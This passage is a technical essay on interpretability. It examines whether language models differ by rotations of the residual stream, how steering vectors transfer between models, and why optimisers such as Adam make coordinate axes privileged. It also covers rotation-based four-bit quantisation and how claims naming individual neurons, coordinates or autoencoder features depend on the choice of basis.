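The fitted rotations looked random. The squared differences between the entries of R and those of the identity matrix add up to 2d minus twice the sum of R's diagonal entries, and the distance between the two matrices is the square root of that total. For a random rotation, the diagonal sum is close to zero, so with d = 512 the distance should be about √(2 × 512) = 32. McCann measured 31.99 on average. The eigenvalues of the fitted rotations were also statistically indistinguishable from those of uniformly random rotations.

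### Why a random-looking rotation proves little

The procedure returns an orthogonal matrix for any two sets of activations, even if the models have nothing in common. If both sets were unrelated random noise, it would return a uniformly random orthogonal matrix. We would therefore expect the matrix to look random whether the two models differed by a random rotation or were not related by any rotation.

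A good fit isn't enough either if the same tokens are used to fit the rotation and to score it. Suppose we record activations for 20 tokens in two unrelated models, and the activations are random unit vectors in 512 dimensions. Within each model, the 20 vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other. Any set of 20 perpendicular unit vectors can be rotated onto any other such set, so the fitted R maps each activation almost exactly onto the other model's activation for the same token. On a 21st token, R would predict no better than chance. More tokens reduce the problem, but even with 2,048, the fitted rotation would reach an average cosine of about 0.4 on the tokens used for the fit and about zero on new ones.

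McCann describes fitting each rotation on a single batch of activations and does not mention scoring it on separate data. A rotation could also be tested at a layer other than the one where it was fitted. Skip connections require a change of coordinates for a whole model to use the same matrix at every layer, so if two Pythia models differed by a rotation, a matrix fitted at layer 2 should also work at layer 5. McCann did not test this prediction, because each point in the network was fitted separately.

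Another weakness of the reconstruction score is that a rotation could score highly by lining up the main directions of variation, even if it matched few individual tokens correctly. The evidence comes from McCann's experiments on a toy model, a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that learned to track nested brackets. The autoencoder scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and only slightly higher, 0.976 to 0.990, on rotated activations from another training run.

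McCann also measured whether each dictionary direction was active on the same tokens in both models, which is harder to achieve by matching covariances. In the Pythia models, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. This suggests that the models share some structure that a rotation can reveal, although measuring how much would require held-out tokens. The rotation still leaves a good deal unexplained.

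Another of McCann's findings is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When McCann trained separate autoencoders on different Pythia models and compared their decoder directions without any rotation, the best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.16. McCann proposes that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But a rotation of the residual stream turns encoder and decoder directions by the same matrix, so it cannot rotate only the encoders. The decoders may match because the autoencoders started training from the same random numbers and their decoders moved little, but this would need a direct test.

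Sweeney used signed permutations to match coordinates between two models, and about half the matches had a negative sign. As a control, Sweeney shuffled the tokens, which destroyed any relation between the models' activations, and repeated the fit 12 times. The share of negative signs was still 0.497, so a share near half is not evidence of real sign flips. A similar shuffle would show how much of McCann's improvement comes from matching tokens correctly.

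### McCann's steering vectors

McCann's abstract says that a fitted rotation transfers steering vectors between models, but the steering experiments applied each vector without rotating it. They therefore show the effect of copying a vector's coordinates from one model to another.

The toy models in the main experiment shared their input and output weights, which McCann froze during training. A vector for nesting depth worked almost equally well when copied to the other models, where its effect at strength 2 was 1.02 times as large as in the original. McCann attributes this to the shared output weights, which fix the direction along which every model must write depth. A copied vector that stopped the model from marking a sequence as invalid needed about four times the strength in the other models to have the same effect. A vector that amplified the signal for closing brackets had no effect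 in its own model at strength 0.5 but reduced accuracy in the others by 0.183. At strength 1, its effect on the others was 8.43 times as large as on its own model.

McCann calls this last result "inverted" transfer. On Pythia, where the models share no weights, McCann tried vectors for sentiment, a bias towards certain names, and the size of numbers, adding them at layer 3. All three showed inverted transfer, changing the next-token probabilities of the other models 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the model they came from.

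"Inverted" is a misleading name for this. McCann measured the change on Pythia by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and does not record whether the text became more positive or more negative. The result shows that a copied vector disturbs another model's predictions more, but gives no evidence that it reverses the intended behaviour. A push in an unrelated direction could easily cause the same disturbance by moving activations away from where they normally lie. McCann predicts that the vectors would transfer if they were rotated first. The failure of unrotated vectors fits that prediction, but it would also be expected if the models' activations had nothing in common.

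### From Qwen2 to Qwen2.5

Sweeney tested a similar question on Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, two generations of a model that have the same width but were trained separately. Sweeney fitted several maps on 70,656 activations from three layers and scored them on an equal number of held-out ones. The score, R², is 1 if the map predicts the second model's activations perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing their average.

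| Map from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | R² on held-out activations |
|---|---|
| Same coordinate numbers | −0.971 |
| Best reordering | −0.742 |
| Best signed permutation | −0.722 |
| Best rotation or reflection | 0.146 |
| Ridge regression | 0.467 |

Ridge regression allows any matrix but penalizes large entries. It predicted less than half of the variation, so much of the difference between these two models is not a linear change of coordinates. The rotation did far worse than ridge regression, but Sweeney had first divided each coordinate by its own standard deviation. This stretches the axes unevenly, so even if two models differed by an exact rotation, a rotation would no longer fit perfectly afterwards. The figure of 0.146 may therefore underestimate how well a rotation fits. Sweeney also fitted one map to all three layers, which is stricter than McCann's separate fits.

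The figures for Pythia and Qwen are compatible because they measure different things. McCann's score measures how well an autoencoder can reconstruct the rotated activations, while Sweeney's measures how well the map predicts the other model's activation on each token. The Pythia models also share an architecture and a training dataset, while Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 are successive generations.

Some individual coordinates did correspond. In the smaller Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, Sweeney kept only the pairs whose match had the same sign on all three of encyclopedia text, maths problems and computer code. This left 28 of the 896 coordinates, ten of them with a negative sign. Sweeney then raised one of these coordinates in Qwen2 and moved its partner in Qwen2.5, each by eight standard deviations, and compared the changes in the logits on held-out text. For the ten pairs with negative signs, the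 average correlation was 0.185 if the partner moved the opposite way, −0.010 if it moved the same way, and 0.022 for a random coordinate. The effect is weak, but the controls make it more convincing than a good fit alone. A dense rotation fitted on all three layers did slightly better, with 0.209.

### Models with a common ancestor

Steering vectors transfer much better between models that descend from the same model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began as Qwen2.5-1.5B and was then trained further on mathematics, which leaves most of the coordinate numbering unchanged. Sweeney made a sentiment vector at layer 14 of each model and used it to steer the other. The percentages compare the transferred vector's effect with that of a vector made in the target model.

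| Map applied to the vector | Base to Math | Math to Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 65% |
| Fitted reordering | 66% | 62% |
| Fitted signed permutation | 67% | 59% |
| Fitted rotation or reflection | 78% | 55% |

Copying the numbers unchanged preserved about two thirds of the effect. The fitted rotation worked best in one direction and worst in the other, so these results give no general reason to prefer it.

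In another experiment, Sweeney randomly relabelled the coordinates in copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned the copies on different texts, and then tried to recover the relabelling from their activations. Matching the start of each run directly to its end gave poor maps. After 1,500 training steps, combining two of these maps to get from one run to another placed 11.4% of the coordinates correctly, and a converted sentiment vector had 18.4% of the effect of one made in the target model. Matching checkpoints two steps apart and multiplying the maps together placed 91.1% correctly and preserved 80.5% of the effect. The averages leave out cases in which even a vector made in the target model did almost nothing.

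For Llama-3.2-1B, the step-by-step maps placed 66.9% of the coordinates correctly and preserved 68.4% of the steering effect. A record of the relabelling would have given the correct position of every coordinate in both models, so much of the lost steering effect may come from errors in the maps, although the models also diverge during fine-tuning.

### Models of different sizes

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* fits a matrix M that predicts Gemma-2-9b's activations from those of the smaller Gemma-2-2b. The two models have different numbers of coordinates, so M is rectangular and can't be inverted.

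*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested whether steering could change the language in which models reply. The steering vector was the difference in mean activation between text in another language and its English counterpart, computed from 100 paired examples and rescaled to length 1. Vectors mapped from one model to the other could switch the language of the replies, even though none of the prompts asked for a reply in that language.

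The conversion rules help to show which recipes for such transfers make sense. Suppose the fitted map is

h_B ≈ M h_A + p

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations on the same token and p is a fixed offset. The offset does not affect a steering vector v, which becomes Mv. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which steers large models with vectors from smaller ones, gives the formula Mv + p instead. If M left vectors unchanged and p were (0, 3), this formula would turn the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which steer in opposite directions, into (1, 3) and (−1, 3), which point in similar ones. The error is harmless only if p is small compared with Mv.

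*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a map between two models' unembedding vectors and applies it to steering vectors. In most cases, mapped vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 changed which of two given options the 8B version chose in much the same way as its own vectors did. But unembedding vectors are read-out vectors, so a map between them may be wrong for steering vectors. If the true change of coordinates doubled the first coordinate, the steering vector (1, 1) should become (2, 1), but a map fitted on read-out vectors would turn it into (0.5, 1). The cosine between the two results is 0.8, so steering could still work with the wrong map.

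*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses separate rules for steering vectors and probes. It fits one map from model A to model B and another from B to A, using neutral text without labels for the concepts it later tests. A steering vector goes through the map from A to B. For a probe, the study replaces h_A in A's score w·h_A with its prediction from h_B. If N is the matrix that maps B's activations to A's, the score becomes w·(N h_B) plus a constant, so the probe's new read-out vector is Nᵀw. When the models have equal widths and the change of coordinates is exact, this is the usual rule for read-out vectors. As a control, the study also uses a Procrustes map, for which both rules give the same vector.

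A vector transferred through an inaccurate map can still steer the target model successfully. Suppose the transferred vector has the same length as the target model's own (native) steering vector, but a cosine of only 0.3 with it. At 3.3 times the strength, the transferred vector pushes activations as far in the native direction as the native vector does, but it also pushes them about 3.2 times as far at right angles to that direction. The behaviour may change as intended while the rest of the model's output suffers. A comparison between transferred and native vectors should therefore use the same strength for both or report the side effects.

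*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) addresses several of these problems. It computes vectors for many words and steers a model towards a word by adding that word's vector to the residual stream. It fits an orthogonal map between two models on one set of words and tests steering on other words with different stems, so the map cannot succeed by memorising the pairs it was fitted on. The comparisons include the target model's own vector, a random direction, and a rotation fitted on mismatched pairs. If correctly paired words give better steering than mismatched ones on words outside the fit, the rotation must have captured something the two models share. The study concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation.

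## Why a trained model's own coordinates are not interchangeable

In trained models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take far larger values than the rest. These outliers vanish when we rotate the stream at random, so the model's own axes differ from random ones, even though a correctly converted steering vector has the same effect in every rotated copy of the model.

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from other axes. The architecture gives the hidden units of an MLP a privileged basis, because a function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately. No such function acts on the residual stream. Once we absorb the normalisation gains into the next matrices, a transformer can compute exactly the same functions whichever axes we use for the stream.

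That fact concerns which functions the network can represent, not which of the many equivalent sets of weights training will produce. Gradient descent from normally distributed random weights should not favour any one set of axes in the residual stream, but a training procedure that handles each coordinate separately might.

### Outlier coordinates

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times as large as any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked why these outliers lie along coordinate axes. If a model's axes were arbitrary, a large feature would point in a random direction and add about 1/√d of its length to each of the d coordinates. In 1,280 dimensions, a vector of length 20 would add only about 0.56 to a typical coordinate, so none would stand out.

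In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with at least one outlier, defined as a value with magnitude above 6. These counts come from a batch of 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each.

Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. They treated the d entries of one token's activation as a sample and computed

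kurtosis = average of (hᵢ − h̄)⁴ / (average of (hᵢ − h̄)²)²

where h̄ is the average entry. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space are close to normally distributed, so a model without a privileged basis should score about 3. A single outlier changes this a great deal. If 1,279 entries are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the last entry is 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

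Elhage and colleagues found that the kurtosis of the trained model's activations, averaged over many tokens, was far above 3. It fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations. A kurtosis far above 3 indicates that the model's axes are not interchangeable with others, but a kurtosis of 3 would not show that they are, because features that lie along the axes could also have normally distributed values.

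### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

LayerNorm could have caused the heavy tails, because its mean subtraction and its gains both depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has one gain for all coordinates and is therefore identical in every rotated basis. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its tails were just as heavy or slightly heavier.

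Floating-point arithmetic was another possible cause. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. With the modified normalisation, Elhage and colleagues could rotate the trained model and adjust its weights to compensate. The rotations raised the test loss slightly on average, but by much less than the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

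Rounding could still matter during training, so the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every component read the stream through the same rotation and wrote back through its inverse, so the components all worked in one coordinate system while the stream held its running sum in another. In the "independent rotations" model, each read and write had its own rotation. Both models trained essentially as well as an ordinary one, so transformers do not need a privileged basis to work.

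In both models, the kurtosis of the stream itself was almost exactly 3. But in the coordinates of the shared-rotation model's weights, the tails were about as heavy as in an ordinary model. If rounding in the running sum caused these outliers, they should have appeared in the stream's own coordinates, where the additions take place. The model with independent rotations had only slightly heavy tails, mainly in its early layers, which suggests that large outliers develop when many layers share the same axes.

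Elhage and colleagues ruled out the other causes they considered and suspected Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, because it scales the update for each weight separately. They called this conclusion provisional, since an unidentified mechanism could also contribute.

### Adam's update depends on the axes

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average s of its square. It then changes the weight by −η m/√s, where η sets the step size. (This leaves out a small constant in the denominator and a correction for the early steps.)

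Consider the weights that write to the stream from one hidden unit. They form a vector with d entries, and after an orthogonal change of basis both this vector and its gradient g turn with the stream. For a signed permutation P and a general rotation Q, with squares, roots and division taken entry by entry:

(Pg)² = |P| g², so Pm/√(|P|s) = P(m/√s)

(Qg)² ≠ Q(g²) in general, so the rotated model's update is not Q(m/√s)

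Here |P| is P with its minus signs removed. Reordering the entries of g reorders their squares, and squaring removes any sign flips, so Adam makes the same update in the new coordinates. A rotation generally mixes the entries before Adam squares them, which changes the update.

On the harbour map, suppose the first gradient is (3, 4). At the first step √s equals the magnitude of m, so Adam's step is proportional to (1, 1). On the turned grid the gradient is (5, 0), and Adam's step is proportional to (1, 0). But (1, 1) becomes (1.4, −0.2) on the turned grid, so the two runs move the weights in different directions. Gradient descent moves along the gradient, so it takes the same step on both grids.

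The algebra shows that Adam can treat the coordinate axes differently from other directions. The most direct way to test whether this produces outliers is to train the same model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. A transformer with 12 million parameters, trained on short synthetic children's stories, develops an excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) of more than 100 with Adam but stays near 0 throughout training with SGD. The comparison uses such a small model because SGD needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The result shows that Adam causes the outliers in this model, although outliers in large language models could have additional causes.

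*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) tests this more specifically. SOAP is an optimiser that scales updates as Adam does, but in a rotated basis that it learns during training. It produced smaller outliers than AdamW, the standard variant of Adam. Running AdaFactor, another optimiser with per-coordinate scaling, in a rotated basis had a similar effect. The outliers therefore depend on the axes along which the optimiser scales, not on adaptive scaling alone. In transformers with 130 million parameters, increasing the small constant in Adam's denominator also reduced the outliers. This fits the explanation, because a large constant makes the denominators nearly equal, so Adam behaves more like SGD with momentum.

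It is less clear why per-coordinate scaling should lead to outliers. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) proposes a mechanism based on the matrix of average products between coordinates. A rotation leaves the sum of this matrix's squared entries unchanged but can move some of that sum off the diagonal. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 0) into one with 2 in every position. The squares add up to 16 in both matrices, but the diagonal's share falls from 16 to 8. The paper argues that Adam is poor at moving the sum off the diagonal, so a few coordinates end up with very large values. Its experiments are on image compression, so they are only suggestive for language models.

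*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that the choice of axes affects more than outliers. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys in each head. Gradient descent kept the two copies together. Adam separated them at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as it separated two copies that differed by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, the two copies' W_QᵀW_K matrices, which determine the attention scores, differed by 56% of their size.

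Singh also compared nine optimisers on recovering a simple hidden matrix from too few measurements to determine it. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one shared scale, all equivariant under rotation, each reached an error below 0.3 at some learning rate. Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor did not reach that error at any learning rate tested.

Even gradient descent depends on the coordinates if we allow stretching. Suppose a model's output depends only on the product uv of two weights, and the loss has slope f with respect to that product. To first order, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes uv by −ηf(u² + v²). If we double u and halve v, the product stays the same, but the next step changes it by −ηf(4u² + v²/4). Attention heads allow this kind of stretching. This is consistent with the broader claim in the title of *Same Function, Different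 Trajectory* (2026) that no standard optimiser is equivariant to transformer reparameterisation.

Newer optimisers may not remove the preference for coordinate axes. Muon is equivariant where researchers apply it, but according to *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the usual recipe trains the embeddings, the normalisation gains and the output layer with AdamW. The embeddings write to the residual stream and the output layer reads from it, so AdamW's per-coordinate scaling still acts on both ends of the stream.

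### A fact about the model that a rotation removes

If we relabel the coordinates of a model with outlier activations using a signed permutation, the outliers remain but appear at different coordinate numbers. If we instead apply a dense rotation to the coordinates, the large activations still lie along the same directions, but those directions no longer line up with the coordinate axes.

| Claim | True after reordering and sign flips? | True after a dense rotation? |
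|---|---|---|
| A few directions carry very large activations | Yes | Yes |
| Those directions lie along coordinate axes | Yes | No |
| The outlier is coordinate 138 | No, except by coincidence | No |

The middle row provides the best objection to the sceptic's premise that a difference between two equivalent descriptions is not a fact about the model. The original model has outliers on its axes and the rotated copy does not, although both give the same outputs. The premise implies that this alignment is not a fact about the model, even though it appears reliably in training runs with Adam, it nearly disappears when training uses different axes in every layer, and researchers can predict which optimisers reduce it.

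When the goal is to predict outputs, a defender of the premise can reasonably define the model as the function its weights compute, and treat the alignment as a fact about the stored weights and their history. But people also train checkpoints (saved sets of weights) further, and Singh's pairs of transformers show that two checkpoints with the same outputs can become different models under the same training. Sweeney points out that a signed permutation can also convert the running averages that AdamW stores, while converting them after a dense rotation would require off-diagonal entries that AdamW does not keep. Sweeney derives this algebraically and did not test it by resuming training.

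The premise is therefore safe for claims about what a model computes, but too strong for claims about how training shaped its weights.

Some of what researchers call privileged does not depend on the coordinate axes. Guda uses the word for the way activations are arranged around the read-out vector of the token a model predicts. While models wrote replies, Guda repeatedly scrambled the highest-variance directions at right angles to this vector. On average, the text first departed from the original at token 1.17, compared with token 22.86 when Guda scrambled a random 12-dimensional subspace. Part of the gap may arise because a random subspace contains much less of the variation, so scrambling it changes the activation less. Guda's high-variance directions come from the model's activations and output matrix, so they rotate with the coordinates, unlike Adam's axes.

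### Rounding to four bits

The choice of axes also matters when engineers quantise a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. A simple four-bit scheme has 15 evenly spaced levels, from −7 to 7 times a step size. If one step size is used for the whole activation, the activation's largest entry determines it.

In the earlier example of 1,279 ordinary entries and one entry of 20, the step has to be 20/7, or about 2.9. Every entry smaller than 1.43 in magnitude then rounds to zero, which is about 85% of the ordinary entries. After a random rotation, the largest entry is usually about 4 and the step about 0.56, so only about 20% of the entries round to zero.

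In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) used this to store Llama-2 70B's weights, activations and cache of keys and values for earlier tokens in four bits. They rotated the residual stream and several of the model's internal spaces before rounding. The quantised model kept 99% of the original's performance on a set of test tasks, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, rose by at most 0.47.

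*SpinQuant* (2024) learns its rotations instead of drawing them at random. It reports average scores on eight tasks for a 70-billion-parameter model with four-bit weights and activations. GPTQ, which adjusts the weights to offset rounding errors but does not rotate them, scored 35.5. Learned rotations raised the score to 61.0, and adding Hadamard rotations, which use matrices whose entries all have the same magnitude, raised it to 71.0. Rotation remains a standard step in this work. For example, *Activation Denoising* (2026) applies QuaRot's rotations by default before rounding weights to three or four bits.

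Two rotations that are equivalent in exact arithmetic can give different results after rounding. *DFRot* (2024) found that randomised Hadamard rotations work better than random orthogonal ones in four-bit quantisation, and traced the difference to rare tokens with extremely large activations. A simple case suggests why. If one entry of 20 dominates an activation with 1,280 coordinates, a Hadamard rotation turns it into 1,280 entries of magnitude 0.56. A random rotation produces entries of uneven size, the largest usually about 1.9, so the quantisation step must be more than three times as large to cover the range.

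These results are consistent with the finding that rotating a model barely changes its loss in floating-point arithmetic. A large entry makes its neighbours less precise when they share a step size, but not in floating point, where each number stores its own scale.

### Numbering inherited from a base model

Models that descend from one base model usually keep its coordinate numbering. Sweeney tested this by matching coordinates between related models on their activations, allowing for sign flips, and counting how many matched the coordinate with the same number and a positive sign. The share was 96.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematical descendant. It was 100% for the Qwen2.5 models and their instruction-tuned versions, and for TinyLlama and two versions trained further on other text. The few exceptions are probably matching errors. In the mathematical model, 29 coordinates seemed to have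 flipped sign, but none did so consistently across four sets of prompts.

The match is close enough to identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B descends from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and all its coordinates matched that model's. The figure was 91.5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which shares the same base model, and 0.2% for Qwen2-1.5B, which came from a separate training run.

Shared numbering also allows people to merge models by averaging their weights. Sweeney fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B to classify news articles and another to classify reviews, then averaged the two. The averaged model classified 91.2% of news articles correctly. When Sweeney randomly relabelled one copy's coordinates before averaging, accuracy fell to 27.0%, although the relabelled copy worked exactly as before on its own. Fitting a signed permutation to undo the relabelling restored accuracy to 91.3%.

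Further training starts from the old weights and changes them gradually, so each feature tends to keep its coordinates. This inheritance does not require outliers or Adam. The coordinate numbers are arbitrary, but they are useful across models that descend from the same weights. Models trained from different random seeds have no common numbering to inherit.

McCann's finding that the fitted rotations between such models look uniformly random is compatible with outliers on coordinate axes. If two models had corresponding outliers, a good rotation would have to map one model's outlier axis close to the other's. A uniformly random rotation would almost never do this, but McCann's statistics describe a whole 512 × 512 matrix, and a few matched axes would hardly affect them. For example, moving axis 17 onto axis 203 adds nothing to the diagonal sum, so the distance from the identity matrix would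 still be about 32.

### Does reading concepts from signs require the standard basis?

*Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026) makes a much stronger claim about a model's own coordinates, often called its standard basis. It argues that each coordinate acts as a separate binary register, whose sign carries content and whose magnitude carries strength. If so, researchers could read concepts directly from the signs, without training a probe or a sparse autoencoder to find directions.

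To find a concept such as "animal", Nalagatla runs each vocabulary token through the model on its own and records the sign of each coordinate of its activation. The method compares about 50 example words with the rest of the vocabulary, keeps the coordinates whose signs best separate the two, and scores a new token by the share of these signs it matches. On 153 concepts in Gemma 3-4B, the method separated held-out examples from other tokens with an average AUC of 0.990, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best single feature of a trained sparse autoencoder scored 0.971.

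Nalagatla also replaced every entry of the final activation with +1 or −1 before the model scored the vocabulary. The intact model's top-ranked token was still among the top five for 55.5% to 93.5% of 200 prompts, depending on the model. Shuffling the signs reduced this to 0%. In another test, a sign pattern built from words for weapons and violence distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones in the early layers of eight models, though each group had only ten prompts.

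The controls include random sets of example words, shuffled signs, random sign flips and untrained models. They show that the sign patterns carry information about concepts and that this information comes from training. None of the controls changes the basis of a trained model. Nalagatla states that a random projection would make individual coordinates unreadable, but does not report testing this.

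Much of the result would probably survive a random rotation. If two vectors are θ degrees apart, they have the same sign in any given coordinate of a randomly rotated basis with probability 1 − θ/180. Vectors 60 degrees apart would therefore agree on about two thirds of their signs, and with 2,560 coordinates the observed share would typically be within a percentage point of that. Counting matching signs is therefore a way to estimate the angle between two vectors in almost any basis.

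The test that discards magnitudes has a similar problem. After a random rotation, an activation's entries are roughly normally distributed, and its cosine with its own sign pattern is about √(2/π), or 0.80. In the standard basis, outliers lower this cosine, to 0.71 for the activation with one entry of 20, so signs could preserve more of an activation after rotation than before.

Nalagatla's comparison with trained probes does not settle the matter either. A probe's weights had the same signs as the concept pattern on 91% to 98% of the selected coordinates, which Nalagatla takes as evidence that the probe is aligned with the axes. But two vectors only 15 degrees apart agree on about 92% of their signs in a random basis. A probe aligned with the axes in the usual sense would have nearly all its weight on a few coordinates. Small neural networks that could combine coordinates nonlinearly did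 hardly better than counting signs, but a linear probe already combines all the coordinates, and can do so equally well after any rotation.

An effect of the standard basis is more likely to appear in the best single coordinate for each concept. Across four language models, these coordinates had an average AUC of about 0.85 to 0.88, and a rotation could spread a signal concentrated in one coordinate over thousands. To test this, a researcher could randomly rotate the stored activations, select coordinates again from the same example words, and repeat the scoring. If the best coordinates then did much worse while the full sign patterns did as well as before, individual axes would have a special role in representing concepts, but reading concepts from signs would not depend on that role.

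## Claims that name individual coordinates

Papers on language models often identify part of a model by its number. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched BERT for the neurons that express particular facts. Sweeney gives an example from their results, in which neuron 2,141 in layer 9 and neuron 1,122 in layer 10 carry the association between Ireland and Dublin. But if the neurons within each layer were shuffled along with their weights, BERT would work exactly as before, and those numbers would belong to other neurons.

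The number assigned to a hidden unit in an MLP is arbitrary, even though the unit itself is not. The nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so shuffling the units changes their numbers but preserves each unit's inputs, activation and effect. Rotating the residual stream generally changes the directions of the coordinate axes, so renumbering the new axes can't recover the old ones.

The table applies this distinction to four kinds of published claim.

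| What the claim names | What the number refers to | What renames it | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinate | One axis of the stream in one set of weights | Reordering the coordinates | A dense rotation |
| MLP neuron | One hidden unit, with its input and output weights | Reordering the units in that layer | Deleting the unit, or retraining it into something else |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | One direction in one trained dictionary | Reordering the dictionary | Training a new dictionary that lacks the feature |
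| Entry in an attribution list | A coordinate, neuron or other part, ranked by a score | Whatever renames that part | Whatever destroys that part, or changes its score |

### Editing a few residual coordinates

Some papers claim that changing a few residual-stream coordinates is enough to alter a model's behaviour. Sweeney proves that, among orthogonal changes of basis, only signed permutations turn every edit of k coordinates into another edit of k coordinates.

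The proof starts with a single coordinate. Let eᵢ be the vector with 1 in entry i and 0 elsewhere. The matrix eᵢeᵢᵀ keeps coordinate i and sets the others to zero. After a change of basis Q, the same operation is

Q eᵢeᵢᵀ Qᵀ = (Qeᵢ)(Qeᵢ)ᵀ

This matrix keeps a single coordinate j only if column i of Q, Qeᵢ, is eⱼ or −eⱼ. If every column of Q has this form, Q is a signed permutation matrix, because two columns of an orthogonal matrix cannot point along the same axis.

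The argument also covers edits of exactly two coordinates. Axis 17 is where the plane of coordinates 17 and 18 meets the plane of coordinates 17 and 203. If Q sends every plane of two coordinates to a plane of two coordinates, it must send axis 17 to an axis. The same reasoning works for edits of exactly k coordinates, for any fixed k smaller than d.

An edit that changes only one coordinate of an activation can change several once the coordinates are rotated. For example, setting the first entry of (2, 1) to zero gives (0, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same edit turns (0.71, 2.12) into (−0.71, 0.71), which changes both entries, though it still removes only one dimension of the activation.

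The theorem concerns all edits taken together, so a particular rotation may still leave a particular edit unchanged. For example, a rotation that mixes only coordinates 1 and 2 does not change an edit of coordinate 17.

The claim that "editing ten coordinates removes refusals" combines two claims. The first is that the edit acts within a ten-dimensional subspace, which remains true after any rotation. The second is that this subspace is spanned by ten of the model's coordinate axes, which a rotation can make false. The second claim could be interesting, because training with Adam puts some large activations on the axes, but it needs separate evidence. Comparing the edit with edits to other ten-dimensional subspaces would test whether the axes matter.

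### Knowledge neurons

In this literature, a neuron is usually a hidden unit of an MLP. Dai and colleagues score each one by its effect on the probability of the correct answer. Let w be a neuron's activation on a prompt, and let P(x) be the probability of the answer when the researcher sets that activation to x and leaves the rest of the model to run normally. The score is

w × (average of P′(x) as x goes from 0 to w)

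This is an integrated gradient. For a single neuron, it equals P(w) − P(0), the probability with the neuron at its normal activation minus the probability with the neuron set to zero. If the probability of "Dublin" were 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the score would be 0.15. Software approximates the average with a finite number of steps. Neurons whose scores exceed a threshold form a first, coarse set of knowledge neurons, and *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) still uses this kind of thresholded score.

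The score does not depend on the numbering of the units. It also doesn't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, because a permitted change of those coordinates leaves every hidden activation the same. Even in a gated MLP, where the sign and size of a unit's activation are conventions, the score stays the same because "normal" and "off" still refer to the same two states.

A neuron's activation carries over less well under a change of coordinates. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) uses the activity of knowledge neurons to indicate whether a model is recalling a fact. Any rescaling multiplies one neuron's activations by the same number on every prompt, so their sizes can safely be compared across prompts. In a gated MLP, it is not safe to compare the activations of two different neurons or to make a claim such as "This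 neuron is positive on harmful requests".

The same is true of claims about a "safety neuron", a neuron that supposedly helps a chat model refuse harmful requests. The neuron's index number is arbitrary, but the effect of switching it off is a property of the network.

But a nonlinear function doesn't guarantee that every neuron is a well-defined object. Suppose two hidden units have identical input weights and biases, so they always have the same activation z. If their output vectors are u₁ and u₂, together they write z(u₁ + u₂) to the residual stream. We could change the first unit's output vector to u₁ + u₂ and the second's to zero without changing the model's outputs. Switching off the second unit would then do nothing, although it might have mattered before, while switching off both units would have the same effect as before.

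Yamins and Nayebi therefore restrict their result about neurons to units that a task uses. For ReLU, this means the unit's input crosses zero somewhere in the data and its output weights are not all zero. A unit whose input is always positive acts as a linear function on the data, so the surrounding weights can absorb it. For softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, they also exclude duplicate units and similar redundancies.

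Under these conditions, they prove that if an affine map (a matrix plus a fixed shift) relates the activations of two networks in two adjacent layers, then each used unit in one network must match a distinct unit in the other, up to scale for ReLU. The theorem is about simple layered networks, so it does not directly cover transformers, which have attention and skip connections. It does explain why the axes of hidden units can be meaningful even though the choice of axes in a linear space is arbitrary.

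### Features of a sparse autoencoder

The directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are also numbered. For example, Sweeney mentions "feature A/1/2357", which Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 as a detector of base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A change of coordinates affects the feature and its number differently.

For an activation h, the autoencoder computes a list of feature activations f and a reconstruction ĥ:

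f = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

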